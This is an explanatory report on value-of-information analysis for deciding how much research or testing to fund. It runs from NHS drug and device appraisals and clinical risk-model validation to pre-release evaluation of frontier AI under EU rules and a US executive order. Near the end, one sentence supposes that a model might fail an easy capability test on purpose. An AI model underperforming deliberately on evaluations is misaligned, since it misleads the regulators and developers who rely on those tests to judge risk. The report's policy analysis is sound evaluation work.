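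Suppose a two-year trial is about to start and will settle the question at no cost to the NHS. If the NHS buys the machine today, a bad result would come too late to save the money. If it waits, it has a 60% chance of buying the machine and treating the remaining 8,000 patients, so the expected net benefit is 0.6 × (£5.6 million − £3 million) = £1.56 million. Patients in the first two years lose an expected £840,000 of benefit, but the NHS avoids a 40% chance of wasting £3 million, which is worth £1.2 million. Waiting is therefore better by £360,000, even though the treatment already looks like good value.

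The answer changes if hospitals can rent the machine for £300 per patient and stop whenever they like. Using the treatment during the trial then has an expected net benefit of £2.16 million, compared with £1.92 million for waiting. The NHS should approve the treatment and let the trial run at the same time.

Claxton and colleagues therefore concluded that cost-effectiveness is only part of deciding whether to approve a treatment. A treatment that looks cost-effective may still belong only in research if approval would make the study impossible. Even if the study could go ahead after approval, large irrecoverable costs may justify restricting the treatment or rejecting it for now. These costs can come from the treatment itself as well as from equipment, because many treatments impose their costs immediately and deliver their benefits over years. An operation, for example, cannot be undone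 if the next year's evidence is unfavourable. Claxton and colleagues thought that few people recognised how much such costs could matter.

### Repairing complex aneurysms

Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018), in *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, applied the checklist to a surgical device for repairing abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgeons can often repair an aneurysm from inside the artery with a fabric-covered tube. About 15% of these aneurysms are complex, usually because they involve the arteries to the kidneys or other organs. For those patients the tube needs windows, or fenestrations, that the surgeon lines up with the branching arteries. The alternative is open surgery.

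The evidence was poor. Ciani and colleagues found 22 studies of the fenestrated device, none of them randomised trials. Seven compared the device with open surgery, and four of those adjusted for differences between the patients. Results differed widely among the four. Compared with open surgery, the odds of dying around the time of the operation were about a fifth as high in one study and five times as high in another. The pooled odds ratio was 0.54, which favours the device.

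The 95% interval for that figure, as an average across studies, ran from 0.16 to 1.88. Ciani and colleagues instead used the range in which a new study might fall, 0.05 to 6.24, because the disagreement between studies was itself a reason for doubt. This was sensible, but it probably raised the value of information, since a wider prior leaves more room for a study to change the decision.

Over a patient's lifetime, the device cost £15,606 more than open surgery and gained 0.209 QALYs, or about £74,600 per QALY. At £20,000 per QALY, that is a net loss of about £11,400 per patient. The probability that the device was cost-effective was 9%. With an estimated 1,782 eligible patients a year in the UK, the EVPI over ten years was £11.2 million, or about £630 per patient if future benefits are not discounted. Perfect information would probably not change the decision, and the NHS would go on using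 open surgery. But if it showed that the device was better value, switching would be worth an average of about £7,000 per patient.

Two quantities accounted for 92% of the EVPI, or about £10.3 million: the risk of dying around the time of an operation with the device, and the odds ratio comparing that risk with open surgery. The rest came from the cost of the procedure. A study of long-term survival might have to follow patients for a decade, but most operative deaths happen within weeks. Ciani and colleagues concluded that a large, long and expensive trial would not be worthwhile, but that a randomised trial with short follow-up, or perhaps a careful observational study, might resolve the uncertainty.

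They did not calculate the EVSI of the short trial, so £10.3 million is only an upper limit on its value. Rough arithmetic suggests that a moderate-sized trial could still capture much of that value. The device's operative death rate in the 22 studies was 2.6%. With the most favourable odds ratio, 0.19, the corresponding rate for open surgery would be about 12%, and even then the device would cost about £29,500 per QALY. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, those rates would mean about 5 deaths with the device and 25 with open surgery, a difference the trial would be unlikely to miss. If the odds ratio were really 0.54, the expected numbers would be about 5 and 9, and chance could easily hide the difference. Missing it would matter little, because the NHS should choose open surgery in that case anyway.

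The answers to the rest of the checklist favoured using the device only in research. It required little irrecoverable investment if hospitals already had suitable operating theatres, although surgical teams would need continuing training. Researchers could run a trial without general approval. The argument for wider use was that if surgeons improve with practice, nobody can learn how good the procedure will become until many surgeons use it. However, German records from more than 40,000 patients suggested that practice had a negligible effect.

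A price cut could also have changed the decision. If the manufacturer had lowered the price from £16,500 to £7,500, the device would have cost about £34,400 per QALY. That was above NICE's usual range when Ciani and colleagues wrote, but it would be just inside the present one. Counting patients in other countries would raise the EVPI, because the UK has few people with complex aneurysms and a trial there would inform surgeons everywhere.

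### How often do analysts calculate VOI?

The aneurysm study is an unusually complete application. In *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments*, Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne (2015) found 203 NIHR reports from 2004 to 2013 that contained both a systematic review and an economic model, which is most of what an analyst needs to calculate VOI. Only 25 of them, about one in eight, used VOI analysis.

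When analysts did calculate an EVPI, they had to decide whether it was large enough to justify more research. Thorn, Coast and Andronis (2015), in *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations*, examined how they did this in 86 studies published up to 2010. Britain accounted for 46 of the studies, the United States for 13 and the Netherlands for 12. Analysts favoured more research in 66 studies, advised against it in 13 and made no recommendation in seven.

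Authors were more likely to recommend research when the EVPI was larger, as they should be. Thorn and colleagues estimated that authors were as likely as not to recommend research when the EVPI was £1.48 million, and more than 95% likely when it was above £10 million. Authors rarely recommended research below £250,000 or advised against it above £2 million. No other factor tested, including the disease, country and funding source, had a statistically significant effect.

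Funders should not copy this pattern as a rule, because the right cut-off depends on the price of the study. Few of the analyses estimated that price, and the estimates ranged from about £172,000 to £17.5 million, so an EVPI of £1.48 million could be well above the price of one study and well below that of another. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from similar EVPIs, and both may have been right. One recommended more research on an ovarian cancer drug with an EVPI of £10.7 million. The other advised against more research on a heart drug with an EVPI of £10.76 million, because a trial would be expensive and the drug's patent would probably expire before it finished.

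Only 7 of the 86 studies went on to calculate an EVSI, which estimates what a real trial would be worth. Authors assumed that the information would stay useful for anywhere from one year to 30, most often ten. Because the EVPI adds up gains over all the patients in that period, an analyst could multiply it several times just by choosing a longer period.

The two counts end in 2010 and 2013, before the fast methods and free software of the last decade had spread, so they may understate present use. But they show that VOI was far from routine when British economists were promoting it most actively, even among analysts who had already built a suitable model.

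### What does NICE ask for now?

NICE's manual, last reviewed in March 2026, requires most of what a VOI analysis needs, but does not name VOI in its instructions on exploring uncertainty or on recommending more research. A company or assessment team has to run a probabilistic analysis and report the probability that NICE would reach a different decision if it knew the true cost-effectiveness of each treatment.

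An EVPI depends on both that probability and how much each change of decision would gain. NICE tells committees to consider the consequences of a wrong decision, but its instructions on uncertainty do not require anyone to multiply the probability by the gain. Resolving a 10% chance of a disastrous error can be worth more than resolving a 40% chance of a trivial one, and a committee that sees only the probabilities could easily rank them the wrong way round.

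NICE uses the reasoning behind VOI more often than the term itself. Before recommending more research, a committee has to consider what the NHS could gain by reconsidering the decision afterwards, whether its own recommendation would make the study harder to do, and how long the results would take. It then uses its judgement to weigh the benefits of immediate access for present patients against the benefits of better evidence for present and future ones. These considerations closely resemble the 2012 checklist, except that NICE does not list irrecoverable costs.

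For medicines, a committee has a further option called managed access. It can use this when a medicine might be cost-effective at its current price but the evidence is too uncertain, provided that researchers can collect the missing data within five years. Meanwhile, patients receive the medicine through a dedicated fund at a temporary price. If the committee turns the medicine down at the end, new patients cannot start it. In the 2012 framework's terms, the temporary price reduces the loss from an early mistake, and the time limit makes the decision easier to reverse. A committee can choose managed access without seeing an EVSI, and so without an estimate of whether the data will be worth the cost of collecting them.

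### Why did use stay limited?

One reason was that many assessment teams at the time of the NICE pilot could not yet run the probabilistic analysis that VOI requires. Claxton and colleagues also thought that some analysts did not see the point of that analysis. *Value of information*, a 2015 article in *PLoS Medicine*, described VOI as still relatively unknown to doctors and medical researchers, despite more than a decade of promotion and use by NICE.

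The funders were a bigger obstacle. Claxton and colleagues expected the NHS programme to be fairly receptive, since it had paid for the first pilot. The MRC and the Wellcome Trust controlled far more money and knew the method less well. Their aims also differed, since a funder of medical science may support a study for what it will teach researchers, even if it will not affect any particular decision by NICE. Such funders were used to judging studies by conventional statistics, while VOI rests on a theory that treats significance tests as irrelevant to decisions. The pilot's researchers warned that some funders might actively reject the method. However, the MRC had recently given a five-year grant for work on it, which was a sign of interest.

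NICE's own procedures caused difficulties too. Its research committee had to consider suggestions from every part of the organisation, but only the appraisal programme could supply VOI results. A committee that used them would have had to compare a sum of money for one topic with an informal argument for another. Appraisals did not all use the same threshold either, so their EVPIs were not strictly comparable. This is still true, because NICE uses a range of thresholds and allows committees to depart from it.

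Funders also had reasons to distrust the numbers. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan pointed out that the data in a model often describe something slightly different from what the decision-maker wants to know, which he called the "data gap". For example, patients in a trial may take their tablets more reliably than other patients. An analyst who ignores this gap will understate the uncertainty and therefore the EVPI. A new trial with the same flaw will also be worth less than the analyst calculates. But Grimm argues that slow uptake makes the calculated EVPI too high, because new treatments have spread through the NHS only gradually. With errors in both directions, a funder cannot correct every result by the same amount.

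Supporters of the method reply that funders cannot avoid these problems by refusing to calculate. Anyone choosing between two trials has to judge, at least roughly, how likely each is to change practice and how much good the change would do. Claxton and colleagues described the usual committee process as an informal and opaque VOI analysis that each member does in their head. They added that voting can distort the result. Suppose four members of a committee think a study is worthless and the fifth thinks it is worth £10 million. The average estimate is £2 million, but the study loses the vote by four to one. Research with a small chance of a large benefit is especially likely to be voted down in this way.

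This is a good answer to the complaint that VOI depends on judgement, because the alternative does too, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about fragile numbers. An explicit calculation can leave out an option or use the wrong model, and a figure of £30.5 million may give a funder more confidence than it deserves. The best protection is probably to show the funder how the figure changes under other reasonable assumptions, as the researchers did in several of the pilot's case studies.

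It is hard to find clear evidence that VOI changed what a British funder paid for. The NICE pilot identified research that deserved more or less priority, but its report does not link any of those findings to a funder's decision. Thorn and colleagues studied what authors recommended, not what funders then supported. For complex aneurysms, a later review found that there was still no randomised trial by March 2017.

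Claxton gives a general reply to such doubts in *Value of information analysis*, a set of slides for PCORI, an American research funder. He argues that nobody ever knows for sure what would have happened without the analysis, and that decisions are better when the people who make them are more accountable to reason and evidence. He is right that nobody can observe the results of a trial that a funder turned down, so it is hard to show that VOI improves decisions. It would be much easier to find out whether VOI changes decisions. A funder could rank its candidate trials before and after seeing the VOI results, and publish both rankings.

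## Has the method been used to decide how thoroughly to test predictive software?

Researchers have used the method on predictive software, though mostly in demonstrations. The closest precedents are clinical risk models, which take facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and give the probability of an event, such as death within 30 days. A model that predicts well in one population may predict badly in another, so researchers usually check it on new patients before doctors rely on it. This check is called external validation. A validation study, like a drug trial, can be too small or wastefully large. The value-of-information calculation is the same for a short formula and a neural network, because researchers only compare predictions with what happened.

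### Net benefit without money

In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculated the EVSI of an external validation study in true positives rather than pounds or QALYs. A true positive is a patient whom the model flags for treatment and who would have had the event, while a false positive is a flagged patient who would not have had it.

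The exchange rate between the two comes from the risk threshold at which doctors start to treat. Suppose they treat everyone whose risk is above 10%. At exactly 10% they should be indifferent. Among ten such patients, one will have the event and nine will not, so the doctors must regard the benefit of treating the one as equal to the harm of treating the nine. At a threshold of 2%, one true positive is worth 49 false positives. For any threshold z,

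net benefit = true positives − false positives × z / (1 − z)

where both are shares of all patients. Doctors can treat nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, treat everybody, or follow the model.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried this on data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 17,796 patients from outside the United States, then imagined that only 500 American patients were available to check it. Forty-three of them died. With a threshold of 2%, the model flagged 41 of the 43 and cleared 147 of the 457 survivors. Compared with treating everybody, using the model would miss two deaths and spare 147 people unnecessary treatment. At that threshold, sparing 49 people counts as much as one true positive, so sparing 147 counts as much as three. The model is therefore ahead by one true positive in 500 patients, and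 one more missed death would have made it a tie.

The researchers estimated the value of a further study by simulating it a million times, much as analysts do for drug trials. In each run they drew a "true" death rate, sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flags) and specificity (the share of survivors that it clears) from the prior. They then drew the new study's counts of deaths, flagged deaths and cleared survivors, combined these with the existing evidence, and recorded the true net benefit of the strategy that now looked best. The EVSI is the average of these net benefits minus the expected net benefit of deciding today.

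At the 2% threshold, perfect information was worth 0.00125 true positives per patient. About 800,000 Americans have a heart attack each year, so this comes to about 1,000 extra true positives a year, or 49,000 fewer false positives. A study of 1,000 patients would capture about 80% of this value, and enrolling more than 4,000 would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, perfect information was worth nothing, because the first 500 patients had left no real doubt that the model was better than the alternatives. More testing was therefore justified for using the model at the 2% threshold, but not at 5% or 10%.

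The result at 2% depends on the prior as well as the data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary death that the model catches and one that it misses. The extra miss brings the model almost level with treating everybody, which raises the value of information.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured net benefit in true positives, so a funder cannot subtract the cost of a study from it. They could therefore plot value against study size but could not pick the best size. They thought converting everything to money would need a far more elaborate model, while much of the appeal of this kind of net benefit is that researchers can calculate it from the validation data alone.

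### Precision or the right choice?

Researchers normally choose the size of a validation study based on how precisely it will measure the model's performance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with one based on decisions. Its example is ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts whether a patient in hospital with COVID-19 will die or need critical care or help with breathing.

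The model's developers had data from nine British health regions and set London aside for testing. Sadatsafavi and colleagues supposed that London had not yet taken part and asked how many patients a study there should include. They based their prior on the other eight regions, which had 70,349 patients. The developers had tested the model on each of these regions in turn, after fitting it to the others. This gave the average gap between observed and predicted risk to within about 0.1 either way. But London is a single region and might be unusual, so the researchers used the wider range in which a new region's gap could plausibly fall, from −0.25 to 0.24.

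They considered four things the study might need to establish. The conventional rule requires a confidence interval of a chosen width. "90% assurance" requires a 90% chance that the interval will be at least that narrow or, for net benefit, that the strategy that looks best in the study really is the best.

| Quantity | Patients needed, conventional rule | Patients needed, 90% assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
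| How well the model ranks patients by risk | 359 | 399 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted cases | 425 | 522 |
| Calibration slope (whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious) | 1,056 | 1,181 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 149 | 306 |

A study that has to satisfy every requirement must be large enough for the most demanding one, which means 1,056 patients under the conventional rule and 1,181 with 90% assurance. Choosing the best strategy needs only 306 patients, because the study has to show whether the model is better or worse than treating everybody, and it can often do this without estimating the size of the difference precisely.

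Sadatsafavi and colleagues chose a sample size of 522 patients. Only the calibration slope required more, and increasing the sample to 1,181 was expected to raise net benefit by only 8.8%. They also simulated the error in the study's estimate of the calibration curve. With 522 patients, the error would mostly be below 0.1, except at very high or very low predicted risks.

522 was a sensible compromise, but it is not an optimum. It is the number needed to measure the ratio of observed to predicted cases. The researchers used VOI only to justify dropping the stricter requirement, and they did not calculate an ENBS. Someone who cared only about the treatment decision could have argued for 306. But some precision is useful in practice, because doctors may refuse to use a model whose performance looks uncertain.

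The figure of 306 has its own weakness, because it is based on a 90% chance of picking the best strategy. Like the probabilities that NICE asks for, that target ignores how much worse the wrong choice would be. A study that uses it may therefore need thousands of patients to distinguish two strategies that are almost equally good.

The calculation also treats the prior oddly. It uses the evidence from eight regions to plan the study, then assumes that London will ignore that evidence and rely on its own data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues did this because it reflects current practice. But the prior information on how many patients deteriorate is equivalent to data from 281 patients. Under this rule, a very small study could even have a negative value, because weak new evidence would replace better old evidence. The usual guarantee that information cannot hurt doesn't apply here, because it assumes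 that people are free to ignore the new information.

### Learning about a model and improving it

A validation study can show only whether doctors should use a model, but data that researchers collect earlier can also improve it. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024) calculate the value of such data in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*. They treat a randomly reweighted version of the existing dataset as the truth, draw a future sample from it, refit the model to the old and new data together, and measure how much net benefit the refitted model gains. Developers could use the result to decide whether to gather more data or move on to validation.

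A study of dental AI shows how easily the two kinds of value can be confused. Schwendicke, Cejudo Grano de Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection*, trained a neural network to find tooth decay on X-rays, using 10%, 25%, 50% or all of a set of 48,771 tooth images. Accuracy rose most between 10% and 25%. They then simulated back teeth over the lifetime of a 12-year-old in Germany. On average, a tooth cost €378 and lasted 62.8 years with the AI, compared with €419 and 60.4 years with dentists alone.

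The AI looked better on both counts, but its accuracy, its price and the patients' risk of decay were uncertain. Perfect information about everything was worth €12.40 per tooth to a payer who cared only about money, and €5.60 to payers willing to spend more to keep a tooth for longer. For the first payer, knowing the patients' risk profile was worth €6.61, knowing the AI's accuracy was worth €0.87, and knowing its price was worth nothing. The values of knowing the risk profile and the accuracy fell towards zero as the payer's willingness to spend rose.

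The cost results suggest why these values differ so much. For low-risk patients, the AI trained on the least data cost €379 per tooth, compared with €326 for dentists alone, so a payer who knew that the patients were low-risk might reject it. For high-risk patients, the AI was cheaper than dentists alone with any amount of training. Knowing only the amount of training would rarely change the decision. If the two groups are equally common, even the least-trained AI costs an average of €415, compared with €420 for dentists alone. The price of the AI matters even less, because the AI saved €27 per tooth at the highest price considered, €12 per use.

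Schwendicke and colleagues describe the €0.87 as the value of training the AI with more data, but it covers only part of that value. An EVPPI measures the gain from choosing better between the AI and dentists alone, and leaves out the gain from having a better AI. Using all the training data instead of a tenth of it cut the cost of the AI strategy by €56 per tooth for low-risk patients and €59 for high-risk patients, far more than the €0.87 gain from finding out how accurate the AI was.

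### Paying for labels

Machine-learning researchers face a smaller version of the same problem whenever they collect labels, which are the correct answers for individual inputs, usually supplied by people. In *HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026), the inputs were recordings from smartphone sensors, from which the software predicted what the user was doing. A developer can adapt such software to each user by asking them to label some recordings, but this takes the user's time and occasionally makes the predictions worse.

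Olayinka used EVSI to decide, for each of 47 people, whether to collect another label, up to a maximum of ten. The calculation measured benefits in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. At the main settings, it deducted 0.001 for each label and 0.01 for harming a user's predictions. The EVSI of the next label was exactly zero every time, so the policy collected no labels. Olayinka then varied the deductions and the minimum worthwhile gain, which produced 10,152 decisions in all. EVSI was above zero in only 72 of them (0.7%), all for the same person.

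The software had little room to improve, since it scored 0.904 without adaptation and ten labels raised the average by only 0.002 with the best of four methods. The rule for adapting also required at least a 90% probability of a worthwhile gain and at most a 10% probability of harm, so a single label would have had to change the estimate a lot. Buying no labels was the best policy in every setting where a label cost 0.001 or more, but in only 61% of settings where labels were free.

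### When one more observation is worth nothing

Olayinka acknowledges that the policy valued only the next label, a limitation that affects many such calculations. An observation that has no value by itself can still be worth collecting as part of a set.

The car buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the gearbox is failing, and she should walk away only if the chance is above one in three. Suppose she can't ask a perfect mechanic but can ask friends who are each right 65% of the time and err independently. If one friend says the gearbox is failing, the probability rises to 32%. She still buys the car, so the opinion is worth nothing. If two friends both say so, the probability rises to 46% and she walks away. Two opinions are worth £71, three are worth £76 and four are worth £124.

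If each friend charges £20, the buyer should ask at least two. But if she considers one opinion at a time, she will ask no one, because the first opinion is worth £0 and costs £20. The same approach would mislead her again after two opinions, because a third adds only £5, but the third and fourth together add £53 and cost £40.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) described this problem in software for medical diagnosis. Such programs usually valued each test as if the doctor would act immediately after seeing its result, because there were too many possible sequences of tests to evaluate. A program could therefore reject every test even when two tests together would have been worth their cost. The paper's solution is to rank the tests by their individual value, then calculate the value of the first two together, the first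 three together, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test and repeats the calculation after the result. This can miss the best combination, but it is much faster than trying them all.

According to *A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024), the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the same effect in general terms in 1984. They pointed out that the first small amount of information may have no value, because it does not change the decision-maker's beliefs enough to change the choice. The paper argues that this depends on how one measures an amount of information. For the car buyer, a weak opinion that she is certain to hear is worth nothing, but a 5% chance of a report from the perfect mechanic is worth 5% of £400, or £20. A cheap test that occasionally settles the matter can therefore be worth running even when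 a test that always gives a slight hint is not.

It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which valuing one test at a time did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. It may not have mattered much in Olayinka's study either. Ten labels cost 0.01 in total, and only five of the 47 people gained more than that with the method that did best on average. A calculation that looked further ahead might have justified buying labels for a few of them, but it would have had to identify them first.

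The validation studies avoid the problem because they value a whole study at once. Software that buys labels as it goes can do something similar by treating a fixed number of measurements as one step, as *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) suggests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use another solution in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*. Their software chooses between several ways of adjusting an image classifier when the images change, for example because of fog. Each label shows which adjustments got that image right. Before it stops buying, the software checks whether any other adjustment could overtake the current best if all the remaining labels favoured it. If one could, the software may buy another label even when no single label has any value. It stops when no other adjustment could overtake the current best, or when a label costs more than an upper limit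 on the value of all further information.

On one standard set of corrupted images, this approach reached an accuracy of about 79% with about 612 labels, while a rule that always requested its full quota used 7,065 labels to reach about the same accuracy. Always using one of the adjustments would have done slightly better without any labels. But on another dataset, where images of the same kind arrived together, that adjustment's accuracy fell to 23%, a failure the developer could not have predicted, while the software that requested labels reached 51%.

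Buying in batches does not help if the prior is overconfident. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated a team that gives each batch of tasks to one of two AI workflows. The first workflow is better when its error rate is below 14%, but the team can discover its errors only by paying for audits. An EVSI rule chose whether to buy 0, 1, 4 or 16 audits at a time. Wang compared the rule's average net value per task with that of auditing a fixed 10% of tasks, first when the error rate stayed at 4% and then when it alternated between 4% and 25%.

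| Error rate expected by the prior | Steady: EVSI rule | Steady: fixed audits | Shifting: EVSI rule | Shifting: fixed audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.676 | 0.662 |
| 10% | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.660 | 0.662 |
| 5% | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.567 | 0.647 |

With the most optimistic prior, the EVSI rule did very well when the workflow stayed reliable and very badly when it did not. A team that always used the first workflow and never audited it would score 0.88 in the steady case and 0.565 in the shifting case, almost exactly the rule's scores, so the rule seems to have led to almost no audits. Under that prior, audits did not appear worthwhile, and without them the team could not learn that the prior was wrong. Requiring a small number of audits regardless of the EVSI calculation would protect against this.

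### From risk models to general-purpose AI

Several features of these cases also apply to general-purpose AI models. Many AI evaluations produce counts of successes and failures, which analysts can simulate much as they simulate deaths and survivals. A developer choosing between two sets of safeguards could also run the same prompts through both, just as Zhang and colleagues score every adjustment on the same image. Only the prompts on which the two sets gave different results would help the developer choose.

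The gap between 306 and 1,181 patients probably has an equivalent in AI evaluation too. A developer who needs to know only whether a model is above or below some danger level may need far fewer tests than a researcher who wants to publish a precise score, unless the model is close to that level. The dental study is also relevant to choosing which tests to run, because the most valuable unknown there was a fact about the patients that more testing of the AI would not have revealed. For a general-purpose model, the equivalent unknown might be how many people will try to misuse it and how skilled they are.

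The biggest difference is in how easily outcomes can be observed. Hospital records show within weeks whether a patient died, so researchers can count how often a risk model was right. An AI evaluation for dangerous capabilities usually measures a substitute for the harm, such as a score on a written test, and nobody has a set of released models with known outcomes to compare it with. The sensitivity and specificity in the release decision therefore have to come largely from judgement. The prior does too, because a new model has no equivalent of eight earlier regions.

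Sampling is also harder. Researchers in London can study a representative group of London's patients, but evaluators cannot draw a random sample of everything people will ask a model to do over the next year. Zhang and colleagues show that if the labelled examples are biased enough to favour the worse option, collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more certain. The heart-attack calculation covered only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, and a similar calculation for an AI model would leave out much of what evaluators worry about.

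A risk model also has one use, while a general-purpose model has thousands. Doctors already treat patients above some risk threshold, and an analyst can use that threshold to work out how many false positives they would accept for each true positive. AI developers have no settled practice that would show how many harmless models they would restrict to catch one dangerous one.

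## How is the amount of AI evaluation decided today?

Developers run many of the tests on their own models before release, so they largely decide how much testing to do. European Union law sets standards for this testing, and a regulator can enforce them. In the United States, developers can choose to give the government early access to a model for a limited time.

### What the European rules require

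The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models' systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. This requirement took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose part on testing is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

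Companies that sign the Code test each model at two levels of effort. During development they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they define, for example whenever the computing power used in training passes a certain amount. Before release they do a full assessment, which must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

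The tests in the full assessment must be at least state of the art. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, for example by giving it tools, better prompts and more computing time. The Code gives few numbers. Sample sizes should be "large enough", and the testing team should have adequate time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too.

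Some provisions follow the logic of VOI without using the term. If a model scores no higher than one that has already passed a full assessment, and the company has no other reason to think it riskier, the company can skip the independent tests. Another provision bases the thoroughness of safeguard tests on how much the release decision depends on the safeguards. If a model is acceptable only because a filter blocks dangerous requests, testers should try hard to defeat the filter. If the model would be acceptable without the filter, the filter needs little testing because a flaw in it would not change the decision.

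Companies also have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and a VOI calculation needs both. But calculating an EVSI requires ranges of probabilities and euros, and companies can instead give their estimates in words, such as "moderate".

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law also requires the Commission's demands to be proportionate, so it cannot insist on every test that might be informative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which grew out of workshops held by the Commission's AI Office, explains how this principle would apply to evaluations. A required evaluation has to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

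A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. "Sensitive" means scores change when a model's abilities change, and "specific" means the tasks are closely related to the risk. Both words had different meanings for the clinical risk models.

An evaluation is necessary if every less burdensome one would be less effective. The burden includes computing, staff time, the cost of developing the test, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

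The article illustrates the necessity test with a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method appears as a curve, because evaluators can run the same method with more samples or better tools. The "frontier" consists of the evaluations whose effectiveness no less burdensome evaluation can match. Any evaluation below the frontier fails the necessity test, and balancing means choosing a point on the frontier.

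In the worked example, a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing test suites are relevant.

| Test suite | What the model has to do | What the results show | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after receiving the relevant code | Failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of risk | Low |
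| BountyBench | Complete varied tasks in conditions closer to those of real security work | How far through an attack the model can get | Higher, because evaluators must connect several systems |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Realistic performance, with more statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

Each suite can reach a level of effectiveness that the other two cannot match at a lower burden, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator might start by requiring HonestCyberEval, and require the others only if the model did well on it or there were other signs of danger. Testing would continue until evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk, but the article does not specify how confident they should be. It calls weighing informational value against burden "an open challenge" and leaves the choice to "a scientifically grounded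 normative judgment".

### Could VOI do the weighing?

Value-of-information (VOI) analysis could in principle weigh an evaluation's effectiveness against its burden. If an analyst measures effectiveness as the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in pounds, and burden as cost in pounds, then EVSI minus cost is the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), and the best evaluation has the highest ENBS. VOI also gives a reason to start with the easy test. A model that cannot exploit a flaw even when testers show it the relevant code will almost certainly fail at CyberGym, so running CyberGym would be very unlikely to change the release decision unless the model had failed the easy test on purpose.

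The best evaluation under VOI is not always the one that the law would permit or require, though. The illustrative drug trial with 900 pairs of patients had a much lower ENBS than the one with 400, but its cost did not outweigh its benefit. A regulator who demanded an equivalent AI evaluation would probably pass the balance test.

Proportionality also depends on who bears the burden. The article advises regulators to consider the size of the company and whether it caused its own difficulties. A company that has left itself only a week for testing before an announced launch has a weak case for calling a longer test excessive. A standard VOI calculation counts the costs of delay equally, regardless of who pays them or who is to blame. An analyst could add weights for these factors, but the weights would have to come from the law.

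The greater difficulty is that no one can calculate an EVSI for any of the three test suites without specifying a prior, a sampling model and a value for the harm. VOI would therefore still require the judgement that the article calls for, but would split it into smaller judgements that a company, a regulator or a court could dispute one at a time. This would be an improvement as long as reasonable people's inputs usually led to the same choice of evaluation, but if small changes in the prior changed the choice from HonestCyberEval to CyberGym, the calculation would mostly show how little anyone knew.

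### Thirty days in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. The original proposal allowed 90 days for the review. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order allows 30 days.

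The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the process is meant to work. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the models go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation objects that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes government-funded research centres as outside assessors because they do not depend on developers for money.

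Participation is voluntary. The executive order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026), but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The public does not know how much testing the agencies consider sufficient. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework in August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or the start date. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

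The American limit of 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code, but the Code's figure protects testers from having too little time, while the American one protects developers from waiting too long. To choose between 30 and 90 days using VOI, an analyst would estimate how much harm another 60 days of testing might prevent and compare it with the losses from delaying the model. The answer would probably vary a great deal between models. A minor update might not justify even a week of testing, while a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors might justify the full 90 days.

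### What developers commit to

Under the EU's Code, each company must write its own safety framework. The framework defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also include a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities and those abilities may improve after the test. A framework document on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the same pattern, with trigger points for light and full evaluations.

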